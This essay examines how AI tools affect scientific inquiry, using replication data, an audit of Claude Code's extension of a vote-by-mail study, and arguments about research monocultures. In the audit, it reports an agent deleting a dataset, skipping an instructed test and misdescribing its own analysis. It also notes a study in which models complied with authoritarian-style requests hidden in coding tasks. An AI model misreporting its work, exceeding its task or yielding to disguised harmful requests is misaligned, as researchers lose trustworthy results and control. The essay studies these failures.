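# Does AI Degrade or Strengthen Scientific Inquiry?

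## How scientific knowledge accumulates, and why AI tools divide scientists

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, write code, analyse data, draft papers and review the papers of others. They disagree about what this does to science. Critics expect researchers to ask a narrower range of questions, publish more than anyone can check, and understand less of what they publish. Defenders expect cheaper analysis, routine checking of published results and faster progress. The dispute is especially active in the social sciences, where much research consists of statistical work on existing data, which AI systems now do quickly and for a few dollars.

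### How a result becomes knowledge

A single study rarely settles a question. Its result becomes part of *cumulative knowledge*, the findings that later researchers can rely on, test and build on, only after other people have examined it. The author makes the result public, usually in a paper and often first as a *preprint*, a version that anyone can read before peer review. In peer review, a journal editor sends the paper to a few specialists, who advise on whether to publish it. Peer review is a *filter*, a step that determines which work gets attention or approval. Another filter is moderation on preprint servers, where moderators can turn papers away. After publication, other researchers may attempt a *replication*, repeating the study with the same data or new data to see whether its result holds. If it does, they can build on it in their own work.

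Scientists go to this trouble largely for *credit*, the recognition that comes from publications, citations and priority for a discovery, and that brings jobs and funding. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton described the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the prestige and the runners-up get little or nothing. The rule has serious defenders, and the philosopher Felipe Romero lays out their case in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) before criticising it. Nobody can sell a finding that everyone can already read, so prestige gives people a reason to produce findings at all. Prestige also spreads scientists across projects. If two research programmes aim at the same vaccine and everyone joins the more promising one, nobody tries the other, which may turn out to be the one that works. Because a crowded programme splits the credit many ways, some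 scientists who want credit move to the other. In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Remco Heesen uses a game-theoretic model to argue that credit also encourages openness, since scientists who care only about credit will often share their results widely.

### Where credit and truth come apart

Scientists get credit when a journal publishes their work, before anyone knows whether the result will last. Romero points out that reviewers check whether the design and statistics look sound but do not repeat the experiment. In 2011 the Cornell psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that seemed to show extrasensory perception. In one, people remembered words better if they practised them after the memory test. Two editors and four reviewers had examined the paper for a leading journal, and it had no obvious flaw by the standards of the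 field. Scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11 per cent. The studies they could not reproduce had been cited about as often as the ones they could.

*Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* (Heesen, 2018) models a scientist who must decide when to stop checking a result and publish it. Let *r* be her confidence that the result will hold up, and let λ(*r*) be the number of studies she can finish in a year at that level of confidence. λ falls as *r* rises, because more care means fewer studies, and it reaches zero at *r* = 1, because no amount of work brings certainty. If journals accepted every correct paper and no wrong ones, her yearly credit would be proportional to *r* × λ(*r*). With Heesen's illustrative curve, λ(*r*) = 1 − *r*², this product peaks at *r*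 ≈ 0.58. She therefore earns the most credit by publishing when she is about 58 per cent confident in a result. Real reviewers let some wrong papers through, and wrong papers often earn citations, which lowers the best stopping point further. The 58 per cent figure depends on the chosen curve, and real scientists care about more than credit. But the model produces pressure to hurry without any misconduct, and Heesen concludes that better statistical habits alone will not remove it.

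Bad statistical habits add to the problem. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when a pattern at least as strong would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if no real effect existed. A *specification* is one particular choice of variables, sample and statistical model. *P-hacking* means trying many analyses and reporting those that give the wanted, significant result. Someone who runs 20 independent tests for effects that do not exist has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one significant finding. Different specifications on one dataset overlap, so the inflation there is smaller, but Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* that it can still be large. They also ran a real experiment and chose afterwards which measurements and conditions to report. People who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger,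 by their birth dates, than people who heard another song, according to the passage reprinted by the Association for Psychological Science in *Scientific "freedom" and the Fountain of Youth*. The difference was statistically significant, but a song cannot change anyone's age, and the three psychologists reported it to show that selective reporting can produce evidence for a false claim.

Through the 2010s, teams of researchers repeated many published studies, and so many failed that people began to speak of a replication crisis. The largest such effort in the social sciences, the SCORE programme, involved 865 researchers and reported in April 2026. The Center for Open Science, in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), distinguishes three checks that are often all called replication. Reproducibility means running the same analysis on the same data,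 robustness means running other reasonable analyses on the same data, and replicability means asking the same question of new data. Tyner and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested the replicability of claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual standard, which requires a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original, 49 per cent held up. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

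That 49 per cent is less certain than it looks. The team tested only positive results, so some shrinkage was inevitable, and thirteen measures of success gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent. López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Evaluation of replication success* and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to judge whether the replication succeeded. Reproducing a paper's results from its own data is a more basic check and easier to score, but the results are also poor. SCORE could obtain the data for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. Journals have since tightened their rules, yet problems remain. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 in that leading psychology journal. Teams could fully reproduce only 28.4 per cent of the articles they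 tested from the raw data, and 58.2 per cent when they started from the final, cleaned dataset.

So checking was already the scarce part of science when AI tools arrived.

### What the tools do

The most familiar tools are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher pastes in a paragraph and gets back a smoother one, or asks for objections to a study design, and does the rest of the work themselves.

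A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes and runs analysis code by itself over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best known. Brookings' *The train has left the station*, an early 2026 commentary by social scientists who had begun working this way, describes the routine. The researcher states the task in ordinary language, often with a file of standing instructions, and the agent produces a plan that the researcher can approve or amend. The agent then looks for data, writes and runs scripts, and corrects its errors until it has produced tables, figures and text. In under an hour, the Brookings group got a twenty-page report on how companies had responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with statistical analyses and replication files. An agent also deleted half of one group member's dataset while tidying it, though he later recovered the data.

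Running an analysis and understanding it are different skills. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, Tom Pepinsky reported in January 2026 that Claude Code wrote and ran statistical code better and faster than he could. But when he let it interpret the output, it misread basic regression results in ways that made them more provocative. He estimated that with a dataset and a codebook he could have a draft article in ten minutes, probably with correct statistics and a wrong interpretation of them. Stronger models have come out since, so his test covers only what was available that winter.

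Some systems produce the whole paper. Project APE, which the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott runs at the University of Zurich, is a serious attempt to find out whether a machine can do policy research unaided. It picks a government policy, finds public data, estimates the policy's effect and writes the article. The project then scores its papers in a tournament against human-written ones that leading economics journals have accepted. AI tools also make it easy to fabricate research. In a *Nature* report that appears in DSHR's Blog (2026), Elizabeth Gibney describes how Raphael Wimmer, who studies human–computer interaction at the University of Regensburg, took 54 seconds to write up an experiment he had never performed, using Prism, an OpenAI writing tool.

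### What critics fear

Some researchers worry that AI will narrow scientific inquiry. The Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, argues that researchers will fit their questions to what automated tools can handle, especially when technology companies fund the work. Crockett and Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist of science, developed the idea of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists mistake the questions their tools can address for all the questions worth asking. They fear a scientific monoculture, in which one kind of method, question or viewpoint crowds out the alternatives. The Brookings group adds that if hundreds of researchers point their agents at one popular dataset, some will find patterns in noise, and the community will have p-hacked collectively even if each member ran a single honest test.

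Another worry is the number of papers AI could produce. The political scientist Kevin Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, thinks academic research would become absurd if every academic produced a hundred times as many papers, since many of his colleagues privately admit that they already barely read. He repeats a complaint from Bernard Forscher's 1963 letter to *Science* about brickmakers so busy making bricks that they forgot about the buildings. Pepinsky had already seen at least half a dozen AI-written submissions at the *Journal of East Asian Studies*. Argyle, Busby and Gubler, in *The Science of Quantitative Social Science in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, fear a growing stock of work that looks like science, with no good way to tell whether it adds anything. Andy Hall, a Stanford political economist who had predicted thousands of dubious papers in political science,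 wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, in July 2026 that submissions had risen massively in parts of the hard sciences but, to his surprise, much less in the social sciences.

The hardest concern to measure is AI's effect on scientists' understanding. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has argued that AI can raise the output of papers while slowing progress, because a shortage of papers never held science back. Sayash Kapoor, who made that argument with him, has also documented researchers in many fields misapplying machine-learning methods and reporting inflated results. Munger argues that people become experts through the years they spend designing a study and revising their ideas, and that the article is what remains of that work. Research assistants have traditionally learned the trade through literature searches, data cleaning and routine analysis, the tasks that AI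 agents now do most cheaply.

### What defenders hope for

Hall is the most energetic of the optimists. In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, an essay in a series that OpenAI funds, he describes a lab where research fellows each direct their own agents, and he sets a goal of a hundred times the knowledge rather than a hundred times the papers. He had an agent extend one of his published studies for about ten dollars. In another project, he and his co-authors randomly assigned hundreds of AI sessions to different working conditions and then surveyed the sessions' political attitudes. They built and ran the experiment in days, whereas coding it by hand would have taken months. Cheap analysis could also help scholars with no money for assistants, though the Brookings group expects rich universities to buy better access if prices rise. Optimism is fairly common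 among people who use the tools. Than (2026) reports in *Why AI Makes This 'The Most Exciting Time'* that most speakers at a Stanford workshop in April 2026 expected AI to raise both the quality and the ambition of social science.

The same cheapness applies to checking. In Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution*, Hall proposes that every new empirical paper should come with proof that an agent has reproduced its results from the raw data, which he thinks could make unreplicable research impossible to publish. That claims too much. An agent that recomputes the numbers tests reproducibility, and a paper like Bem's might pass. But given how few articles teams could rebuild from raw data, even this modest check would be worth having, and it now works at scale. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*,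 ran an automated workflow over 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, and a flagged discrepancy need not overturn a conclusion.)

Hall also hopes for research that stays open and current. An agent could rerun a study of elections after each new election, and anyone could copy the code, change a choice they disagree with and compare the results. In an early sign of this, two other people published new analyses within an hour of Hall releasing data on political fundraising emails in the summer of 2026. He concedes that incentives work against this, since academics still earn credit for original journal papers and very little for improving someone else's code.

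The two camps agree on a good deal. Hall himself warns about narrow questions, hasty results and "p-hacking on steroids". Munger opposes a ban on AI, which he thinks would turn academics into something like a dockworkers' union, and he wants the tools to do the drudgery so that people have time to read. Much of their disagreement comes from different guesses about which part of the work AI will make easy.

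Heesen's model, though not about AI, suggests why that guess matters so much. Suppose a scientist divides her time on a study between producing the paper and checking the result. If a tool cuts only the production time and she wants credit, she does best to publish sooner, with less confidence than before. If it cuts only the checking time, she does best to check more. If it cuts both equally, her standards stay the same, but the number of papers multiplies, including wrong ones, and reviewers have no more time to read them. The questions to ask about any use of AI in science are therefore which work it speeds up and who checks the results.

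## An AI agent extends a published study on voting by mail

In January 2026 Andy Hall, a Stanford political economist, had Claude Code reproduce one of his published studies and extend it with data from newer elections. The agent took less than an hour. Graham Straus, a PhD student at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had not previously worked on the project, then spent several days checking the result by hand. Hall knew of no earlier audit of this kind. The audit shows with unusual precision which parts of a study the agent could do.

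### What the original study measured

In the spring of 2020, with COVID-19 spreading, many American scholars and officials wanted more people to vote by mail. President Trump said that no Republican would ever win again under such a plan, while a former Obama campaigner feared that Democratic voters would lose out. *Universal Vote-by-Mail Has No Impact on Partisan Turnout or Vote Share* (Thompson, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Hall co-wrote, tested whether universal vote-by-mail, under which officials mail a ballot to every registered voter, raised turnout or helped either party.

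States that vote by mail already lean more Democratic than other states, and the gap has grown, so simply comparing states would be misleading. But counties in California, Utah and Washington switched at different times, so the researchers could compare counties in the same state, with the same statewide candidates on the ballot, using a method called difference-in-differences.

In an invented example, turnout in county A rises from 50 to 56 per cent after the county starts posting ballots to everyone. County B, in the same state, keeps its old system, and its turnout rises from 48 to 52 per cent. The 6-point rise in A overstates the effect of the policy, because something else, perhaps a close governor's race, lifted turnout in B by 4 points. Subtracting B's change from A's gives the estimate: (56 − 50) − (52 − 48) = 2 points.

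The subtraction is only valid if turnout in A would have risen by the same 4 points without the policy. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption, and nobody can observe it directly. If Democrats had already been gaining a point on Republicans at every election in A but not in B, the method would wrongly count that point as an effect of mailed ballots.

Thompson and colleagues had up to 126 counties and elections from 1996 to 2018, so they made all the comparisons at once with a regression:

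*Y* = β × *VBM* + γ + δ + ε

*Y* is the outcome in one county at one election, such as turnout. *VBM* is 1 if the county had universal vote-by-mail and 0 if not. γ is a constant for each county, δ is a constant for each state at each election, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. β is the effect of the policy, which is 2 points in the example. They ran the regression without county trends, then with a straight-line trend for each county, then with a curved one, to allow for counties where the outcome was already changing before the policy.

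Turnout rose by about 2 percentage points in all three versions. The Democratic share of the vote rose by 2.8 points in the version without trends, but by only 1.1 and 0.7 points in the others, which suggests that most of the apparent gain was gradual change unrelated to voting by mail. The researchers concluded that universal vote-by-mail modestly raises turnout and favours neither party. They also measured the Democratic share of the people who voted and the share of ballots that arrived by post. Claude Code had to reproduce twelve coefficients, or estimates of β, one for each of the four outcomes in each version.

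### What Claude Code did

Hall used AI to prepare the job too. As he told the podcast host Matt Grossmann in Grossmann (2026), *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, he gave the ordinary Claude chatbot the old paper and its public replication files and asked for a plan. The plan became a long instruction file that named data sources, analyses and even software packages. Hall always adds a standing order that the agent must test its code before reporting that a task is done. Claude Code then worked in stages:

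1. It downloaded the study's data and code and translated the statistical commands from Stata, a commercial package, into Python.
2. It ran the regressions on the original data. All twelve coefficients matched the published ones exactly.
3. It collected county election results for 2020 to 2024 from state election offices and other public sources, and the number of citizens of voting age from the Census Bureau.
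4. It worked out when each California county had switched. Every county in Utah and Washington had already done so.
5. It merged the new data with the old, ran the regressions again, made tables and figures, and drafted a paper.

Claude Code reported back after each stage, and Hall did little more than tell it to continue. According to the draft, universal vote-by-mail raises turnout by about two percentage points and has no systematic effect on the Democratic vote. Hall estimated in Free Systems that the job cost about $10, compared with roughly $1,040 for two days of a skilled graduate student's time.

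The exact match on twelve coefficients is an easier kind of reproducibility test, because Claude Code began from the study's final, cleaned dataset. It did not rebuild that dataset from raw sources, the step where so many of the recent psychology articles failed. The extension is the more interesting half of the experiment because Claude Code had to find and clean the data for the new elections itself.

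### What the human audit found

Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, report how Straus checked Claude Code's work. He updated the study himself without AI, looking up when each county had switched, gathering election results, and writing his own code. He then read through Claude Code's work looking for the source of every discrepancy. Hall commissioned the audit and helped write its summary, so it was not fully independent, but he and Straus published the mistakes in detail.

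For the races that both Straus and Claude Code collected, their figures for turnout and for the Democratic vote correlated above .999. (Hall's later essay gives the figure as above .99.) Claude Code dated the switch correctly for 29 of 30 California counties. It recorded Imperial County as switching by 2024, but the county didn't vote to switch until 2025. Straus had made the same mistake at first, because the state's website was confusing.

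A correlation covers only the races that both datasets contain, and Claude Code had left many out. It collected no results for governor or senator in Utah and Washington in 2020 and 2024, although the original study used such races. Claude Code's data lacked 262 of the 611 county results that Straus gathered for the new period, or 43 per cent. Fifty-eight of the 262 come from California's 2021 recall election, which Straus chose to add. The omission barely changed the estimates, because every county in Utah and Washington was already voting by mail and so offered no comparison. The same omission could have changed the answer in a study with a different design.

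The audit treats two estimates as central: the effect on the Democratic vote share with curved county trends and the effect on turnout without trends. The last column of the table follows from a change in California's law. All figures are in percentage points.

| Effect on | Original study, to 2018 | Claude Code, to 2024 | Straus, same definition of the policy | Straus, all California counties switched by 2020 |
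|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The original study counted a California county as switching when it adopted the Voter's Choice Act, a state law that let counties post a ballot to every voter. In 2020, because of the pandemic, California had all counties post ballots to every voter, and it later made this permanent. From then on, every county had the policy, including those Claude Code recorded as not having it, so the new elections had no counties without it to use as a comparison. Claude Code kept to the old definition and did not flag the change. Hall thinks most research assistants would have done the same, and that only an exceptional one would have questioned the instructions. When Straus used the date on which voters actually began to receive ballots, the estimated effect on the Democratic vote was three times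 Claude Code's. It was still under one point, and each of these vote-share estimates has a standard error of 0.3 or 0.4 points, so the study's main conclusion still holds.

Claude Code also skipped a test that might have exposed the problem. It had been instructed to check whether the effect changed after 2018. Straus ran that test and found that the policy raised turnout by 2.3 to 2.6 points up to 2018, depending on how he handled county trends, and that between half and nearly all of that gain disappeared afterwards. California's statewide mailing is a likely reason. The Public Policy Institute of California also judges, in *How the Voters Choice Act Changed Turnout in California*, that the mailing probably muted the act's effect. Claude Code's draft pools the two periods into a 2-point figure, which hides the difference. The skipped test looks worse than the missing races, which Straus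 and Hall call the most important error, because the purpose of the extension was to learn something from the new elections.

Claude Code's work was weakest where it went beyond the original study's design. It wrote that one analysis covered only the California counties that eventually switched, but its code explicitly included counties that never did. It put many different checks into one table without explaining them, and it kept poor records of how it had gathered the data. Straus and Hall judged these extra analyses not very good, but "well within the norm for political science papers."

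Hall answers such lists by comparing AI with human researchers. Marginal Revolution's *Andy Hall advice on AI and economic research* (2026) quotes him admitting that he has seen Claude make many more mistakes since, then asking whether human researchers are perfect and replying "Hell no." The Imperial County error supports him. But the comparison of $10 with $1,040 leaves out the cost of checking. Straus had to redo the whole extension to find its errors, so if every AI-written paper needed an audit like his, the saving would vanish. Hall tried a cheaper alternative, asking other AI systems to review the paper. None of them found the missing elections or the Imperial County mistake, though he had not tested them exhaustively. The agent had cut production time far more than checking time, which in Heesen's model rewards haste.

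All this comes from one paper, which Hall knew thoroughly and which used tidy public data. He calls it "kind of a best case".

### The argument for a "100x research institution"

Hall asked his students what a paper with a hundred times the effort of the vote-by-mail study would look like, if a job that might have taken a hundred hours now took one. He did not think it would be a hundred updated studies of election rules. In his essay on 100x research for the Roots of Progress Institute, he proposes an institution in which people supply the questions and the judgement and agents do most of the execution. He had expected such labs to be small, but his own grew to more than ten fellows because he found that every agent needed someone to come up with ideas and guide it.

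Faster analysis of old data would not be enough for this, since researchers can only study policies that some government has tried. Hall therefore wants social scientists to build things and test them. One project from his lab gave five leading AI models 138 requests inspired by the methods of authoritarian governments. Claude and ChatGPT refused every direct request, but all five models complied almost every time when the same purpose was hidden in a coding task. Hall also wants public benchmarks for questions with checkable answers, such as the result of an election. He takes as his example the million-dollar prize that Netflix offered in 2006 for better film recommendations, which drew thousands of teams by setting a precise target. AI can also check published work, and Hall's Stanford colleague Yiqing Xu has taken this furthest. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) ran an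 automated workflow on 384 political science studies.

The essay appeared in a series that OpenAI funded through a grant to the Roots of Progress Institute, which says it keeps editorial independence. The essay urges AI companies to fund researchers and philanthropists to move money from conference travel and five-year grants to small teams with large computing budgets. Hall also discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, an investment firm. A seller of AI tools therefore helped pay for an argument that scholars should buy more of them, though none of these ties affects the audit.

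The measured gains for ordinary researchers are smaller. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, describes a trial that began in March 2026. The trial recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two free months of Claude Code. After six months they had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than a control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. They were also more likely to use AI for robustness checks (39 per cent against 28). Academic publishing is slow, so some of the extra projects may yet become papers. Even so, a 14 per cent increase in projects is far smaller than a hundredfold gain. Writing code is only one part of a study, and the question, design and data sources in Hall's experiment were settled before it began.

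### Hall's three risks

The most obvious risk Hall raises is speed. Slow publication is partly dysfunction, he writes, but it also gives reviewers and seminar audiences time to catch errors, and fast research could shape policy before anyone notices the mistakes. His own extension was public for six days before the audit appeared. In Gilson (2026), *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, he nevertheless says that his lab releases new research every week, because AI companies change their products too quickly for anyone to wait. He wants slower, closely reviewed work to continue alongside it.

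Hall considers over-quantification a subtler risk, and in some ways a more dangerous one. AI is very good at things that researchers can count and much worse at historical, theoretical and interpretive work. An institution that favours the work AI does well could drift away from questions about legitimacy or meaning, which may matter most. Hall's own proposal for benchmarks would increase that risk, since agents do best when they have a score to improve. Hall (2026), *Our Free Systems Fall Grants program*, lists projects his lab has since funded, including a study of AI's role in homogenisation, a fall in the variety of questions, methods or conclusions across a research community.

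He also doubts that AI will change what academics earn credit for, and cites evidence from his own project. He put the vote-by-mail data and code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and about 70 people made their own copies. This delighted him because he had hoped for open, cumulative research. Later he asked Claude Code to go through the copies and summarise the new ideas in them. It reported that "virtually none of them do anything", as nearly all were unchanged. Copying a project takes one click and extending it now takes little more than a request, so people lacked a reason to do it. The two people who quickly analysed his fundraising emails in the summer of 2026 perhaps had one, because those data were new and nobody had yet published the obvious findings.

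### Genres and normal science

Within weeks, the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote about "the Andy Hall Experiment" in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, published in Programmable Mutter. He thinks Hall's incentive problem and the technology will make each other worse. Young scholars need publications, and journals reject most submissions. When someone finds a kind of paper that gets through, others copy its methods, data and style of argument until it becomes a genre. Farrell's example is the survey experiment, in which researchers randomly vary the wording of a question or the scenario before it. The format makes it easy to tell the kind of story about cause and effect that reviewers want, but he thinks few of the resulting papers teach anyone much about politics.

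Farrell argues that language models are machines for detecting and reproducing genres. He compares them to Yugoslav singers of the 1930s, who composed long tales in performance by fitting stock phrases and themes to the occasion. If a type of paper has a settled form, a model can produce endless competent variations on it, so the most common research will be the easiest to automate. Work will then crowd into popular questions and methods, a pattern he believes a study of 40 million papers has already found for older forms of AI. He does not think this is inevitable. Shared forms help scientists coordinate, and musicians have used Autotune, the pitch-correction software, to make both bland pop and some very strange music. He also regards Hall's experiment as close to the best use of the technology, because replication is important work that few people want to do.

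On replication, he cites Seva Gunitsky, an international relations scholar who had just finished three years as an associate editor of the journal *Security Studies*. Gunitsky saw plenty of bad AI writing there as submissions doubled or tripled, but the worst manuscripts were so easy to spot that the chief editor could reject them without review. In Hegemon's *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, however, he writes that Claude Code's paper looks like a typical quantitative article, which he would never read but someone interested in the subject might. He considers such work what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the competent, incremental research that fills in an accepted framework. Gunitsky expects AI to be most useful for replication before publication, which few people do now because it is tedious. He thinks that once anyone can produce a sound paper, editors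 will spend less time asking whether a result is right and more asking why it matters. He also fears that readers faced with many adequate papers will rely even more on the prestige of journals, which would make academia more elitist.

The vote-by-mail case gives Farrell some support. The design was already standard when Hall's group used it. Other researchers had applied it to Washington in 2013, and *The participatory and partisan impacts of mandatory vote-by-mail* (Barber and Holbein, 2020) reported much the same findings for Washington and Utah a few months after Hall's group did. When Claude Code had to add its own analyses, they had the usual form of a political science paper but not much insight. It also missed the one thing that had changed, the California law, which fits Farrell's claim that language models are poor at recognising novelty. But research assistants would often have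 missed it too, as Hall says, and Hall had asked for an extension of an old paper, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent would have found a better question.

A reader who commented on Farrell's post pointed out that the instructions to Claude Code were longer than the paper, and argued that a study Hall could script in such detail was bound to be easy to automate. Hall's reply to this kind of criticism was that Claude wrote the instructions, so their length is a poor measure of his effort. That is fair as an account of his labour, but most of the decisions in the script came from the 2020 paper, whose authors had spent months on it.

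Gunitsky's view fits the successful part of the experiment better. Claude Code reproduced the published numbers exactly, for a few dollars, and nobody had to find a volunteer to do it. But the automatic checks he hopes for before publication have a limit. Rerunning code will reveal that a table does not match its data, but not that a state has changed its law. In this case, it took a person who knew the subject to notice the change.

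The agents have improved since. Hall now says that the task he set in January "feels almost trivial". In November he and Andy Myers published *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), which tests AI systems against the work of Hall's PhD adviser. It reports that the newest models design better studies than the adviser's published ones but mostly fail to pick better questions. The test covers only one scholar in one corner of political science, but it suggests that Farrell was too pessimistic if he expected the models' methods to remain competent imitation. His and Gunitsky's doubts about the models' choice of questions have held up so far.

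## The argument that AI tools create scientific monocultures

Farrell's worry about genres and Hall's about over-quantification resemble a broader argument from March 2024, before coding agents were in common use. Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that scientists who trust AI tools for sensible reasons could, as a community, come to study a narrower range of things without noticing. They do not oppose all use of AI, and their argument does not depend on the tools giving wrong answers. Better models would not remove the risk and might increase it, since people trust impressive tools more readily.

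### Four jobs for AI

Messeri and Crockett read papers in which scientists proposed uses for AI, and sorted the proposals into four roles.

| Role | Stage of research | Problem | What scientists hope for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Designing a study | There is too much to read, of uneven quality, and readers are biased | A tool that summarises the literature impartially and suggests hypotheses |
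| Surrogate | Collecting data | Real data are slow, expensive or difficult to get | Simulated data, including language models that answer surveys in place of people |
| Quant | Analysing data | Datasets are too large or complex for people | A tool that finds patterns people would miss |
| Arbiter | Reviewing papers | There are too many papers, and reviewers are biased | A tool that judges merit and predicts which findings will replicate |

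Each role creates work for the others. Surrogates produce datasets so large that researchers need quants to analyse them, and researchers then need arbiters to judge the extra papers that result and oracles to summarise them. All four roles are meant to increase output and reduce human bias.

### From trust to monoculture

No scientist understands a whole field alone, so scientists rely on what their colleagues know and have to decide whom to trust. In the experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite, people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, required careful thought or came with a heavy workload, and when human bias was unwelcome. Scientific research has all these features, so Messeri and Crockett infer that scientists will tend to treat AI tools as expert colleagues.

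The next premise is that people who rely on someone else's knowledge overrate their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, though they had no basis for this. People who search the internet for explanations make a similar mistake, as do students who answer test questions with AI assistance. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to fall into the same *illusion of explanatory depth*, believing that they understand something more deeply than they do. A scientist might use an AI quant that predicts a phenomenon with 97 per cent accuracy and conclude that she understands it. But a model can predict well even if it has little in common with the process that produced the data.

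Messeri and Crockett argue that if AI tools make research cheaper, scientists will do more research that uses them. They compare the result to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. In what they call a monoculture of knowing, the questions and methods that suit the tools crowd out the rest. They see a precedent in the move to online studies, when questionnaires, which are easy to put on a web page, became more common than measurements of behaviour. AI tools favour whatever researchers can quantify. A tool's developers also make dozens or even hundreds of judgements about its training data and design, and teams that cannot afford to build their own tools adopt those judgements without seeing them. The illusion of exploratory breadth then keeps scientists from noticing what the tools leave out.

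A monoculture of knowers is a loss of variety in the people who do research. Background and training influence which questions scientists ask and which answers satisfy them. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that researchers' topics correlate with their race and gender, and that teams whose members think differently solve problems better. If AI tools take over the work of a varied group of people, research will increasingly reflect the viewpoints of the tools' developers and those in the training data. Scientists are under an *illusion of objectivity* when they believe that a tool has no viewpoint or can represent everyone's.

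These illusions hide the narrowing. New findings keep appearing and the tools seem impartial, so researchers see little reason to ask what is missing.

In the 2026 essay, Crockett adds that companies control the leading tools. OpenAI has not disclosed its models' training data, and companies adjust their models without notice, so researchers may be unable to check a model for bias or get the same output twice. Crockett, whose lab uses machine learning to study social media, does not recommend giving up automation, but asks social scientists to build tools for specific tasks, to insist on open models with documented training data, to defend funding for interviews and ethnography, and to disclose industry funding and encourage research without it. Open models would help with reproducibility, but labs that all rely on one open model could be as uniform as labs that all rely on a closed one.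 Funding other methods would address monoculture more directly.

### Why a community needs variety

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains why a scientific community may do worse if everyone uses the best method. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proof that no force could be strong enough to move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift. Kitcher thinks science was better off for their stubbornness, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

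He makes the point precisely with a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. If *n* labs use a method, its chance of success is

*P*(*n*) = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and *k* is how quickly extra labs help. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. Suppose there are ten labs, *p* is 0.5 for method A and 0.3 for method B, and *k* is 0.3 for both. A lab working alone has a 13 per cent chance with A and an 8 per cent chance with B. If each lab considers only these chances, all ten choose A, and the community has a 48 per cent chance. But the tenth lab on A adds less than one percentage point, and it would add almost eight if it worked on B instead. The best division is six labs on A and four on B, which gives a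 63 per cent chance.

As with the two vaccine programmes, ambition can bring a community close to that division. Suppose the lab that makes the discovery wins a prize, and every lab using the successful method is equally likely to make it. If all ten labs use A, each has about a 5 per cent chance of the prize, while a lab that switches to B has about 8 per cent. Labs will keep switching until seven use A and three use B, where the community's chance of a discovery is 62 per cent.

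Kitcher's formula long predates today's AI tools, but it can represent one that doubles the productivity of each lab using method A and does nothing for method B.

| Labs on A and B | Chance of success without the tool | Chance of success with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 48% | 50% |
| 8 and 2 | 59% | 63% |
| 7 and 3 | 62% | 67% |
| 6 and 4 | 63% | 70% |
| 5 and 5 | 62% | 71% |

The community should now move labs away from A, because A needs fewer of them, but labs seeking the prize move towards it. When an eighth lab joins A, the community's chance of success is 63 per cent, about one point better than before the tool existed. With fewer labs on A, it could have been 71 per cent. If every lab joins A, the chance falls to 50 per cent, which is worse than a well-divided community could manage without the tool.

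Different numbers would give different results. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon also argue, on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes models like Kitcher's behave quite differently. The example shows that a useful tool can draw labs in the wrong direction, but not how often this happens.

Variety can also disappear because scientists share evidence quickly. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four medical researchers and a new treatment that is, unknown to them, better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favour it try it, and both get mildly discouraging results. Each such result would occur 40 per cent of the time if the treatment were better and 60 per cent if it were worse, so the chance of getting two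 is 16 per cent. When all four pool the results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now favour the old treatment, so they stop testing the new one and get no further evidence that could correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

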